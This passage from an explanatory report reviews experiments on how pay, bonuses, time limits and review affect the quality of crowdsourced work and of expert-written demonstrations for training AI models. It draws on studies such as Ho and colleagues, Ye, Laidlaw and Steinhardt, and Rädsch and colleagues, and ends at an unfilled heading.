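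Ho and colleagues tested bonuses of $0.05, $0.50 and $1 on top of the $0.50 base pay. They found no improvement from the $0.05 bonus (10% of base pay), an improvement from the $0.50 bonus (100%), and diminishing gains at $1. A $15 bonus on a $60 demonstration is 25%, which is between the 10% and 100% bonuses they tested.

The researchers also ran three other tasks with the same base payment and a possible bonus of $1:

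| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Accuracy without a bonus | Effect of the quality bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding typos | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute | Not given as a percentage | 1.3 more typos out of 20 |
| Deciding whether two images differ | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute | Not given as a percentage | More correct answers than under any fixed payment |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear relationship | 95.2% | No clear effect |
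| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear relationship | 75.4% | No clear effect at any of three thresholds |

Almost everyone could already read the handwriting, so a bonus could improve little. The audio clips left plenty of room for improvement, but replaying a clip doesn't help much if you can't understand the accent. Ho and colleagues concluded that a quality bonus helps only on tasks where trying harder improves the result. They took the idea from Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, who reviewed 74 papers and found that performance pay helped in laboratory tasks of this kind, such as remembering items or coding words.

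The evidence that the bonus works is moderately strong. It worked in repeated experiments and on two quite different tasks, but several of the differences only just reach statistical significance, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The evidence that effort-responsiveness explains the effect is weaker, since it rests on four tasks and on a correlation between time and quality. Careful people may be both slower and more accurate, so making everyone else take longer might not help. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work does not establish cause.

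### Two conditions for buying care

Whether extra effort improves the work explains only part of the disagreement with Mason and Watts. The traffic pictures, like the audio clips, may have been too hard for more effort to help. But Ho and colleagues mainly attribute the disagreement to workers' beliefs about rejection. Mason and Watts gave their workers additional instructions, which may have made clear how good the work had to be. The proofreaders had no such guidance, so they did more to avoid losing their pay when more of it was at stake. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not rerun the picture-sorting task to check it.

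They express the idea in a model where the worker chooses the quality q that maximises

U(q) = p × A(q) + b × B(q) − c(q)

The base payment is p, the bonus is b, and c(q) is the worker's cost of producing an answer of quality q. A(q) and B(q) are the worker's estimates of the chance of getting the base payment and the bonus. Making an answer slightly better is worthwhile for the worker only if it raises p × A(q) + b × B(q) by more than it raises c(q).

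Suppose the accountant earns $60 per accepted answer with a possible $15 bonus, and looking up the insurance premium takes fifteen minutes that are worth $10. If the accountant thinks the lookup will raise the chance of acceptance from 90% to 95% and the chance of the bonus from 40% to 60%, it adds $3 + $3 = $6 to expected pay, so guessing pays better. With a $40 bonus, the lookup adds $3 + $8 = $11 and is worth doing.

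Pay can therefore make a given worker take more care only if effort improves the work and the worker expects the improvement to raise the chance of being paid. With the accented audio, effort did not improve the work. With a fixed reward and near-certain acceptance, better work hardly raises the chance of payment.

### Which bonuses work, and on whom

How an employer judges quality can matter as much as the amount it pays. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. Workers did better than a control group when their pay depended on other workers' answers. One successful scheme had workers predict their peers' answers, and another docked their pay for disagreeing with their peers. The remaining schemes made little difference, but this is weak evidence against bonuses in general because, as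 Ho and colleagues point out, the quality bonuses were only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents.

A vendor can't pay for agreement between whole demonstrations, but it could pay for agreement on single facts, such as whether lease payments are deductible. That would reward the most common answer, which is a problem if most people share a misconception.

Yin, Chen and Sun varied the size of the bonus. Their workers did two tasks in a row, either clicking alternating buttons for three minutes or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid 1 cent plus a quality bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. When the bonus stayed the same across both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on quality. But every worker was offered a bonus of at least four times the base payment, so even 4 cents may have been enough to get their full effort.

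Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 more clicks than those who stayed at 4 cents, on a task that required over 400 clicks for the bonus. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents found fewer differences in the second pair of pictures, with a drop of 0.62 out of five from the first pair relative to workers who had 4 cents throughout. A vendor that cuts its rates during a project might therefore get worse work than one that paid the lower rate from the start. The figures cover only people who correctly reported whether their bonus had changed, so the effect may be smaller among less attentive workers.

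Some workers need no bonus. Yin and Chen (2015), in *Bonus or Not?*, had people look for a word that appeared 11 times in a grid of letters. Workers earned 5 cents for each of the nine grids in a session, and on some grids they could earn another 5 cents by finding the word at least nine times. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the first 50 workers and used it to decide whether to offer later workers a bonus on each grid.

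The researchers valued each high-quality answer at 15 cents and subtracted the bonuses they paid. By this measure, the best of their three automated methods scored 27% higher than offering no bonus, and offering no bonus scored higher than offering one every time. The best method offered bonuses on an average of six grids to workers who did well on half their grids or fewer, and on an average of about 0.5 grids to everyone else. It obtained 19% more high-quality answers than offering bonuses on a random half of the grids, at roughly a quarter of the cost.

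Yin and Chen describe the method as focusing on "lazy" workers and leaving "diligent" ones alone. The figures show where the program placed its bonuses, but not whether the low scorers were lazy or whether each of them responded. Some may have just been bad at word puzzles. The researchers add that good workers could leave in the long run if worse workers get more chances to earn a bonus. Accountants on the same project would probably notice this difference if they discussed their bonuses.

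### Who takes the job and who comes back

The typo experiments do well at isolating pay's effect on how carefully people work. All workers saw the same offer before accepting and read one article each, so the groups could not differ much in who took part or how much they did. In the image task, workers saw their pay in advance, but Ho and colleagues had recruited them for 5 cents each before randomly assigning them to different offers. About equal numbers finished under each offer. Mason and Watts let people choose how much to do, so pay's effects on quantity and accuracy can be measured separately. None of these experiments shows whom a higher rate would attract, because the researchers deliberately excluded that effect.

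A higher wage might make workers try harder because they have more to lose, or it might bring in better workers, whose *reservation wage* (the lowest pay they would accept) is higher. Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tested for both effects in an online field experiment. Hassairi found that higher wages caused more effort, and that differences between workers also had a substantial effect on performance. The finding on effort supports the assumption in the spot-check calculation that a well-paid job gives the worker something to protect.

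Pay also affects whether workers return for later sessions. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) recruited 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a half-hour set of personality and reasoning tests, and invited them to repeat it some weeks later. The first session paid $0.50, $1 or $2. The second paid the same amount, twice as much or four times as much. Of the workers offered $0.50 for each session, 18% came back, compared with 70% of those offered $2 and then $8.

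Better-paid workers were also more satisfied with their pay, although they didn't enjoy the work more or report trying harder. The quality of their answers hardly changed with pay. Auer and colleagues counted correct answers to five attention checks, looked for long runs of identical responses and compared each person's answers across the two sessions. People with higher starting pay gave more consistent answers about their personality, but most of the other measures showed no clear pattern.

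These measures can detect someone who clicks at random much better than someone who reads every question but stops thinking hard, and workers already passed an average of about 4.5 of the five checks. The recruitment notice also stated the pay for both sessions, so different rates may have attracted different people, and the experiment can't distinguish that effect from a change in how carefully people worked. The retention result is more useful to a vendor, because a writer who leaves after a week takes away everything they learned about the project.

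### Piece rates in workplaces

Workers on Mechanical Turk may never deal with the same requester again, but research in ordinary workplaces covers longer relationships and larger sums. Edward Lazear studied a car-glass company that switched from paying installers by the hour to paying them for each unit they fitted. Ho and colleagues recount that performance rose significantly. Lazear attributed part of the gain to the same installers doing more and part to a change in who worked there. He could follow individuals through the switch, but the company didn't assign the pay schemes at random, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

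A badly fitted windshield is also usually discovered, because it leaks and the customer comes back to complain. If a writer guesses an insurance premium in a demonstration, the error may never lead to a complaint that anyone can trace to that writer. Piece rates could therefore work well for windshield installation but badly for demonstrations, even if installers and writers respond to money in the same way.

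Field experiments that measured quality separately have had mixed results. The economist Sebastian Fest reports that performance pay strongly increased output with no loss of quality, although workers could easily have been less accurate. High and low piece rates had similar effects on output. Telling workers beforehand that the employer expected them to do well reduced output by 5%.

Hong and colleagues offered workers in Chinese factories bonuses for quantity and had inspectors check product quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers produced more but quality fell, though the drop in quality was statistically clear only among those whose base pay was flat. Workers already on piece rates had presumably traded away most of that quality for quantity before the experiment. If the pattern carries over to written demonstrations, the riskiest change for a vendor would be to add a volume bonus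 to writers' hourly pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model allows for both results, because the harm to quality depends on how much care workers give up to produce each extra item. A piece rate can raise output without lowering quality if workers were previously idle for part of the day. If they were already busy, they have to spend less time on each item to produce more. An accountant who spends ninety minutes on an answer, most of it on research, has little idle time to use for extra answers.

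### How far the results apply to written answers

None of these experiments varied the pay of experts writing long answers, and two 2025 papers on AI data work don't test this either. The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues involved no writing, and every group had a bonus. *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2025) argues that developers have an economic incentive to invest in higher pay and clearer instructions, but it is about annotation. Any conclusion about demonstrations therefore has to come from comparing demonstration writing with the tasks that were studied.

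More effort improves only some parts of a demonstration. With another fifteen minutes, an accountant comparing leasing with buying for a baker can look up the insurance premium, redo the sum that left out the resale value, or notice that the baker asked for a table. Extra effort helps with these tasks, as it does with looking for typos. But an accountant who never learned that leasing and buying are taxed differently may not think to check the rules, and extra time may then help no more than replaying an audio clip one can't understand. A bonus should therefore reduce skipped research and missed instructions more than it reduces gaps in expertise.

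Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Ho and colleagues planted the typos themselves, so they could score every proofreader exactly, but a quick review of the baker's answer mostly measures its format and fluency. The typo experiments are therefore good evidence that a bonus would improve the parts of an answer that reviewers reliably check, but poor evidence that it would improve the rest.

The effect of a surprise raise may also depend on the length of the work. Ho and colleagues found no benefit from presenting additional pay as a surprise in the image experiment, where tasks took an average of 8.8 minutes. Gilchrist and colleagues had found a benefit on oDesk, a marketplace for larger jobs. Workers who accepted a three-hour job at $3 an hour and then learned that they would get $4 did better than workers who knew from the start that they would get $4. Goodwill may affect work more over three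 hours than over nine minutes, and writers can stay on a project for months.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting accountants on identical terms, assigning them at random to a flat fee or a fee plus bonus, and having experts check every claim without knowing how each accountant was paid. At the rates in the earlier example, writing an answer and checking it fully costs $240, so a trial with 1,000 answers would cost about $240,000 before bonuses. That is a large sum for a university research group but a small one for a leading AI developer.

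## Experiments on time limits

Researchers have come closer to directly testing the effect of hurried writing than the effect of pay. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had people write each demonstration in a minute or two and fine-tuned a model on the results. They were studying what happens when the people who train a model can't do the task reliably, so they used time pressure to make the answers unreliable.

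### A model trained on hurried answers

Online workers answered 1,000 instructions drawn at random from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for AI assistants. They were told to spend between one and two minutes on each answer and not to use Google, ChatGPT or any other outside source. Each worker got 15 instructions plus three easy check questions, such as how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", where any answer containing "3" or "three" passed. These checks could catch workers who weren't reading the questions, but not those who guessed at harder instructions.

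The workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's for the same instructions. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of haste, though GPT-4 may be wordier than most people. Some answers were also wrong. One worker was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and described an unmapped forest in nature.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 70B on these demonstrations and then used the model to improve them. They split the demonstrations in two and trained a copy of the model on each half. Each copy then answered the prompts from the half it hadn't seen, because a model tends to repeat mistakes it has memorised from its own training prompts. Workers compared the new answers with the human ones, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. In both rounds of this process, the workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate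 confidence more than 20% of the time. The replaced answers included the one about the unmapped forest.

In each round, the researchers replaced up to 100 of the 1,000 demonstrations with model answers that workers had confidently preferred, then fine-tuned the original model again. GPT-4o judged each resulting model's answers to a set of test instructions against reference answers. By this measure, the model improved in both rounds. The researchers also used workers' comparisons for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts an already fine-tuned model to favour the answers people prefer. Depending on the DPO settings, the model either improved slowly or improved quickly and then levelled off.

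### How a model can surpass its demonstrations

In other experiments, Ye and colleagues used small language models instead of hurried people to write the demonstrations. The tasks included maths problems and database queries with known solutions. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it write demonstrations for new prompts, and fine-tuned a larger model on those flawed demonstrations. The larger model always did better than the small one, but it did much worse than an identical model fine-tuned on correct answers.

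A fine-tuned model can therefore make fewer errors than its demonstrations contain, partly because it already has knowledge from pretraining. Llama had presumably learned a good deal about random forests before it was trained on the worker's answer. This knowledge helps less against errors that many writers repeat, and Ye and colleagues expect errors in long answers to be mostly systematic rather than random. For example, the model may learn to make up insurance premiums if every hurried accountant does so.

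Replacing demonstrations also helped in these simulations. In one maths experiment, the larger model's accuracy rose from 36.5% after one round of replacement to 38.5% after three. With DPO, it fell from 35.9% to 34.6% over the same number of rounds. Replacing demonstrations without first comparing the two answers made the models worse on every task.

A developer might therefore be able to repair some of the damage from hurried writing by having people compare answers, which is fairly quick. This works only if they can recognise the better answer. They probably could in the random forest example, but not when an answer contains a guessed insurance premium.

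### What the human study can't show about time

Ye and colleagues showed that a model can learn something useful from answers written in under two minutes. They had no group that wrote without a time limit, so their study doesn't show how much better the same people would have done with ten minutes.

The ban on outside sources makes the effect of time even harder to isolate. A worker who has never heard of a random forest would gain little from extra time without a search engine. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign writers to a short or long time limit and let half of each group search.

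The people comparing answers were also in a hurry and couldn't look anything up. They may sometimes have preferred the model's answer because it was more fluent or detailed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rushed people may make different errors from people who find a task truly difficult. The tasks were also much smaller than those on the Mercor project Dzieza described, which took hours each.

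### When less time gives better labels

Several experiments on labelling compared different time limits, and some found that shorter ones were better. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), online workers judged how relevant documents were to a search topic. Workers agreed more closely with expert judgements when they had a time limit, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

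Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the experiments in more detail. Without a limit, the median worker took about 13 seconds per document, but a few took around ten minutes. Judgements that took between 5 and 25 seconds agreed best with the experts. Maddalena suspected that the very slow workers were also doing other things, in which case a limit would mostly remove time that they weren't spending on the document.

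In the next experiment, each document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, but workers could still answer afterwards. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the agreement between experts and the combined answers of five workers. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Viewing limit | Workers in the US | Workers in India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
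| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The low scores at 30 seconds may be partly due to inexperience. Every worker saw the two 30-second documents first, and the untimed experiment had shown that people's first two judgements tend to be worse, probably because they are still learning the task. The drop at 3 seconds is stronger evidence that the time limit lowered scores, since workers had had the most practice by then.

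Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested much shorter limits on photographs of dogs. They studied limits partly to make pay fairer, because a limit narrows the differences in hourly earnings under a flat fee. They randomly assigned 30 people to see each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, then had them choose the breed with no time pressure. Average accuracy was 88.3%, 97.8% and 96.0% respectively, after the researchers merged two terrier breeds that people found hard to tell apart.

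The 0.1-second limit probably did reduce accuracy. The small drop between 1 and 2.5 seconds is much less certain because each group had only about ten people. Boredom may also explain the drop, since participants couldn't answer until the photograph disappeared, and four in the 2.5-second group complained that the pace was too slow. Lim and colleagues recommend letting workers submit early. Their comparison with unlimited time is weak because it relies on an older dataset with different images and workers.

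The shortest limit reduced accuracy most when the dog was small in the frame, from 95.0% at one second to 68.8% at a tenth of a second. When the researchers kept only the labels on which enough of three participants agreed, 99.6% were right even at the shortest limit. However, only 161 of the 250 photographs got such a label at that limit, compared with 212 at one second.

### Correcting hurried work with statistics

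Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, designed a task in which mistakes were unavoidable. Workers watched a stream of images, each visible for 0.1 seconds, and pressed a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. They typically reacted about 0.4 seconds late, after several more images had gone by. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so a program could combine their key presses and work out which images had probably caused them.

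With five workers, 97% of the images the program selected were correct, the same as with an ordinary majority vote among three workers who took as long as they liked. The fast method used 0.5 seconds of work per image, compared with 5.1 seconds for the ordinary one. But it found only 81% of the images it should have found, compared with 96% for the ordinary method. A developer with plenty of images can accept this loss and label more of them.

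The method did badly when workers had to press the key for images *without* a dog. They found only 31% of these images at 0.1 seconds per image, and needed 0.5 seconds per image to find 90%. People can spot a dog at a glance, but they have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Checking that a written answer contains no false claims is similar, because the reviewer has to check every sentence.

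Fast workers also tended to miss unusual examples. In the image task, 72% of the missed images were atypical of their category. Similarly, a hurried accountant might give the usual advice about leasing and overlook something unusual about the baker's business.

Krishna and colleagues excluded writing from their method for two reasons. Typing speed often limits how fast people can write, so they can't write an answer in a fraction of a second. A program also can't combine several people's open-ended answers the way it combines key presses.

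### Finding the point where more time stops helping

Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, propose a way to measure how long a task should take, which nobody can tell from the instructions alone. They give workers the same kind of task under several time limits, in random order, and record the error rate at each limit, counting unfinished answers as errors. They recommend at least seven limits and ten workers, which costs less than $5 for a task that pays two cents.

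As the time limit increases, the error rate usually starts high, falls steeply once people have enough time to finish, and then levels off. Cheng and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the results to find the time at which the error rate reaches 10%. Workers who looked for a spelling mistake in a sentence took 10.9 seconds without a limit, but the curve reached a 10% error rate at 5.5 seconds. A six-second limit would probably have caused few extra errors on this task, but a three-second limit would have caused many.

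The same method could work for a single, checkable part of a demonstration. Suppose the share of accountants who guess the baker's insurance premium depends on the time limit t, in minutes, as follows:

E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 45)/10))

The 45 is the limit at which half the accountants guess, and the 10 determines how gradually the share falls. An accountant's time costs $100 an hour, so each additional 15 minutes costs $25. If the developer would pay $300 to prevent a guessed premium, the benefit of each increase is:

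| Time limit | Share who guess the premium | Benefit of the last 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 82% | – |
| 45 minutes | 50% | $95 |
| 60 minutes | 18% | $95 |
| 75 minutes | 5% | $40 |
| 90 minutes | 1% | $11 |

The best of these limits is 75 minutes. A 90-minute limit would reduce guessing further, but not by enough to justify the extra time.

Other defects would have different curves. Most accountants would probably include the table within half an hour, so the curve for missing tables would be flat by then. The curve for an obscure tax rule might never fall much, because some accountants don't know the rule exists. A vendor that measured only how often reviewers rejected an answer might see the curve for missing tables and conclude that 30 minutes was enough.

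A flat curve of error rate against time limit can mean either that people have enough time or that they fail however long they have. Cheng and colleagues' summary measure of effort, the area under the curve, doesn't distinguish these cases well. They rescale the error rates to compare different tasks, so a task that people find difficult at every time limit can get a low effort score. A vendor would also have to look at the remaining error rate.

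Cheng and colleagues note that for work without a fixed answer, such as an editorial, someone would have to evaluate each response. The method is therefore expensive for demonstrations, but possible. Testing seven time limits with ten accountants would require 70 answers. These would cost at most $16,800 if the longest limit is 90 minutes, based on the earlier estimate of $240 to write and fully check each one. Ten answers per limit would give only a rough curve, but it could reveal a limit that was far too short.

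### Time spent on longer written work

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, recorded how long 297 people took to write two professional briefs with an AI model's help. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a large client. Participants worked at their own pace for up to 80 minutes. Those who took longer did not write better briefs, once the researchers accounted for which version of the writing tool participants used.

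For the first brief, about half the participants used a version of the tool that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts. They took an average of 27.8 minutes, compared with 16.4 for the others, and scored 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary version and both groups took just under 11 minutes. Those who had used the planning version for the first brief still scored 0.07 points higher. This small advantage suggests that better planning can improve a brief without making it take longer.

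However, a time limit could still be harmful despite the lack of a link between time and quality. People chose how long to work, and those who found a brief difficult may have taken longer and still done worse. This happened in the older image data that Lim and colleagues examined. Of the participants they compared, 2,425 spent longer on average on the images they got wrong than on those they got right, and only 118 did the opposite. The extra time almost certainly didn't cause the errors, because harder images both took longer and led to more mistakes.

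The AI model also did much of the writing. For the second brief, 40% of participants copied a large part of the task's wording into a prompt, even though the best briefs in the study earned a £20 bonus. Someone who does this can quickly produce a reasonable brief, which an accountant writing without AI can't do. Another AI model scored the briefs, and its scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores, which would make a weak link between time and quality harder to detect.

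These results differ from those of the typo experiments by Ho and colleagues, where people who took longer found more errors. People in that task used the extra time to read the same text more carefully. Those writing AI-assisted briefs may have used it to plan more, or may have just been waiting for the model and rereading its output.

### Which tasks suffer from a time limit

A time limit does little harm if workers can see everything they need and recognise the answer quickly. It can even help by discouraging distractions. Lim and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this can also hold for longer tasks. Wu and Xie found that a time limit did not reduce people's overall performance at searching online, and that shorter limits reduced distracted browsing. Walczyk and colleagues found that mild time pressure improved students' reading comprehension but severe pressure reduced it.

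A limit is likely to do more harm when the worker has to find information, check it and revise a draft. Suppose the accountant normally spends 90 minutes on the baker's question: 5 reading it, 40 on research, 15 on calculations, 20 on writing, and 10 on checking and revising. With a 60-minute limit, the accountant still needs 40 minutes to read the question, do the calculations and write an answer, which leaves 20 minutes for research, checking and revising instead of 50. The limit cuts the total time by a third, but it cuts the time for those three tasks by 60%. A 45-minute limit would cut it by 90%.

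The accountant would cut these parts because reviewers are least likely to notice. Time pressure and quick review therefore reinforce each other. If the project required a source for every figure, the accountant would have more reason to protect the research time and might shorten the prose instead.

Revision is also easy to skip, because a first draft already looks like an answer. An accountant who forgets the resale value of the van might notice the omission when rereading the question, but won't have that chance if they submit the draft as soon as it is finished.

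The form of the limit also matters. In the experiments by Maddalena and by Lim and colleagues, the document or image disappeared, but the worker could still answer and be paid. Lim and colleagues warn against letting a task expire without payment after someone has worked on it. A writer who faces that risk has a good reason to submit an unfinished answer.

A limit on average time is also less restrictive than the same limit on every item. If one prompt needs 30 minutes and another needs 90, a writer can do both properly within an average of 60, but a fixed limit of 60 minutes leaves the writer 30 minutes short on the second. The average helps only if writers get a mixture of easy and hard prompts, because a specialist who receives all the hard ones would exceed it every week.

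## Experiments on review, editing and spot checks

How much a time limit harms demonstrations depends partly on the review that follows. Reviewers can improve demonstrations directly by correcting or rejecting bad ones. Review can also change how writers work, by teaching them what a good answer contains or by making them expect bad work to be caught. The experiments provide stronger evidence for this effect on writers than for the direct one.

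### Find, fix and verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening and proofreading. The researchers had noticed that about 30% of workers' responses to open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors, inserted a single character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced the word "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

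To limit both kinds of problem, they split each edit into three stages, a design they call *Find-Fix-Verify*:

1. Find: six to ten workers each mark passages that need work. The program keeps a passage if at least 20% of them mark it.
2. Fix: three to five other workers see the whole paragraph but can rewrite only the marked passage.
3. Verify: three to five new workers vote for the best rewrite or flag the bad ones. Nobody who wrote a rewrite can vote.

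Workers who choose what to fix tend to pick the easiest error, so this design has one group choose the passages and requires another to fix them.

The Verify stage was only moderately accurate. Workers shortening text produced 126 suggestions, 37 of which were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of the ungrammatical suggestions and 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, which lowered the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20%. Voters could see these errors in the sentence itself, so they would probably have caught fewer errors that take research to detect.

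Proofreading went better. Workers found 33 of the 49 errors in five test texts, and the program corrected 29 of those 33, even though 28 of the 62 rewrites it could choose from were ungrammatical. The voters here picked the best of several rewrites instead of flagging bad ones, and picking the best may be easier. If so, a vendor could get more from its reviewers by asking them to choose between two or three versions of a difficult paragraph than by asking them to approve one.

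Workers found but didn't fix four errors, each next to a more noticeable error in the same passage that they did correct. They also missed errors that took knowledge of the subject to spot. Splitting the work also introduced mistakes. For example, two workers shortened different parts of one sentence, and their cuts didn't fit together. In the baker's answer, one person could correct the van's purchase cost in the table while the recommendation still relied on the old figure.

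Bernstein and colleagues did not compare their design with a single editor working on the whole paragraph, so they didn't establish that splitting the work itself improves editing. They report that a grammatical error in their own paper got past eight authors and six reviewers before the workers found it. This fits the idea that several people looking specifically for errors can find ones that many ordinary readers miss.

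### Checking one draft or comparing two

In most staged review, each person reads what the last one produced. Alternatively, two people can do the same work separately and a third, an arbitrator, can settle any differences. Hansen, Schone and colleagues (2013), in *Quality Control Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing*, compared the two designs at FamilySearch, a genealogy organisation whose volunteers transcribe historical records. Having one volunteer check another's transcription took significantly less time than arbitration but was less accurate for some fields.

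In arbitration, any disagreement between transcriptions shows the reviewer exactly where to look. A reviewer who sees only one transcription has to suspect an error before looking for it, and has no reason to suspect a plausible misreading of an old surname. But arbitration only works when the answers should match, and two accountants answering the baker separately would differ in almost every sentence.

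A vendor could still have a second person redo the parts of a demonstration that have one correct answer. In the earlier breakdown of the accountant's time, the calculations took 15 minutes, which costs $25 at $100 an hour. If a second accountant redid them without seeing the first total, comparing the two totals would expose the missing resale value, unless both accountants forgot it.

### What quality staff added at annotation companies

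The largest test of the checks vendors do before delivery comes from medical imaging. For *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues paid four annotation companies to outline surgical instruments in video frames of keyhole surgery. Quality staff at each company looked at every image and corrected the outlines where they thought it necessary. Customers normally see only the corrected version, but the software firm that ran the projects also saved the outlines from before the check. The researchers designed the projects to look like ordinary commercial orders so that the companies would not suspect an experiment.

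They also varied the instructions. The shortest version had 168 words, the next had 446 words with more examples and counterexamples, and the longest had 961 words plus pictures, including some of rare cases. Different annotators worked with each version. The table gives the share of images with a severe error before and after the quality check. An error was severe if the annotator missed an instrument or marked something that wasn't one.

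| Company | 168 words | 446 words | 961 words with pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

With the shortest instructions, the four companies averaged about 20% severe errors both before and after their quality staff checked every image. At Company 2, the check made the results worse. With the longest instructions and no check, the average was about 12%. Longer instructions, which have to be written only once, therefore reduced severe errors more than paying staff to check every image.

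Rädsch and colleagues conclude that the companies' checks brought marginal improvements, if any. This is fair for the typical image, since the median score for how well an outline covered the instrument rose by less than 2% at best. But most outlines were already good, so the median had little room to rise. In a few cases, the checks did more for the worst images. At Companies 2 and 3, they removed about a third of severe errors when staff had the 446-word instructions. They were also more likely to help when an image was hard to read, such as when instruments overlapped or were underexposed.

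The number of corrections was a poor guide to quality. Company 1's staff changed about one image in three and Company 4's one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better work with both of the longer sets of instructions. A vendor that judges reviewers by how many changes they make could reward needless changes.

All the annotators knew that someone would check their work, so the study measured only what the corrections added, not how careful the annotators would have been without a check. The researchers also gave the same images to 708 Mechanical Turk workers. About 20% of those workers' images were spam (deliberately poor work submitted for the money), whereas the companies delivered none. The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk cost. The expectation of review may have contributed to the difference in spam, but the companies' annotators were also employees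 in shared offices who used a different annotation tool and handled 72 images each, while the Mechanical Turk workers handled four.

### Whether the imaging result applies to prose

A person checking an outline can judge it from what is on the screen, but a reviewer of a written answer has to look up facts like the baker's insurance premium elsewhere. If staff often leave visible errors in place, reviewers who only read an answer through will probably miss more of the hidden ones. Review may therefore work less well on prose than the imaging result suggests.

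In other respects it may be too pessimistic. Written answers probably have more defects than these outlines did, which gives a reviewer more to correct. A senior accountant reviewing a junior one may also know tax rules that the junior doesn't, whereas the annotators and the quality staff worked from the same instructions. Both groups had to guess when the instructions didn't explain a case, which could be why the checks achieved so little with the shortest version of the instructions.

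The advantage of better instructions should carry over to some defects but not others. An instruction to subtract the resale value and give a source for every figure would prevent some faulty reasoning and skipped research, but it wouldn't teach anyone to read a balance sheet. The companies also couldn't ask the researchers about the instructions, so the written instructions probably mattered more than they would on a project where writers can ask questions.

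### Feedback that writers can use

Corrections made after submission don't help writers with their next answer unless the writers hear about them. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tested two kinds of feedback. Mechanical Turk workers were each paid $1.50, regardless of quality, to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. Another rated each of its own reviews against a checklist, with items such as whether the review compared the product with others. An expert assessed the third group's reviews against the same checklist and added comments, which the writer received one review later. Both feedback groups could revise their reviews.

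An expert who didn't know which group each writer was in rated the original, unrevised reviews from 1 to 9:

| Feedback | Average rating | Writers analysed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.69 | 49 |
| Expert assessment | 6.01 | 36 |
| Self-assessment | 6.35 | 20 |

Self-assessment and expert feedback both led to better reviews than no feedback, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Ratings in the self-assessment group rose by about a quarter of a point with each review they wrote, while ratings for writers without feedback stayed flat. Writers revised 56.5% of their reviews after expert comments, compared with 24.8% after self-assessment. Self-assessment looks like the better choice because a checklist takes almost no work to reuse, while the expert spent about 60 hours on assessments.

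The evidence is fairly thin, though. Dow and colleagues analysed 105 of their 207 writers, excluding those who plagiarised, those who left early and those whose work the expert didn't reach in time. More people dropped out of the feedback groups, and the researchers acknowledge that weak writers may have left when they realised somebody would judge them. Mechanical Turk workers who rated the same reviews saw no clear difference between the groups. Self-assessment can't replace review, because writers rated their own work 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

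Feedback also did little to reduce copying, the most blatant shortcut. Twenty-five of the 207 writers copied reviews from elsewhere, and they were no less common in the groups with feedback. A checklist can help someone who is trying to write a good review, but it doesn't prevent someone else from pasting one in and ticking every box.

Reviewers may also learn from the work they review. In *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014), workers who had reviewed other people's work did better on later tasks than workers who had only produced their own. A vendor could therefore have new writers review a few answers before they write any, although their verdicts would be less reliable than an expert's. The study also found that combining several reviewers' separate judgements usually gave better assessments than having them discuss the work as a team.

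### Expert help with difficult questions

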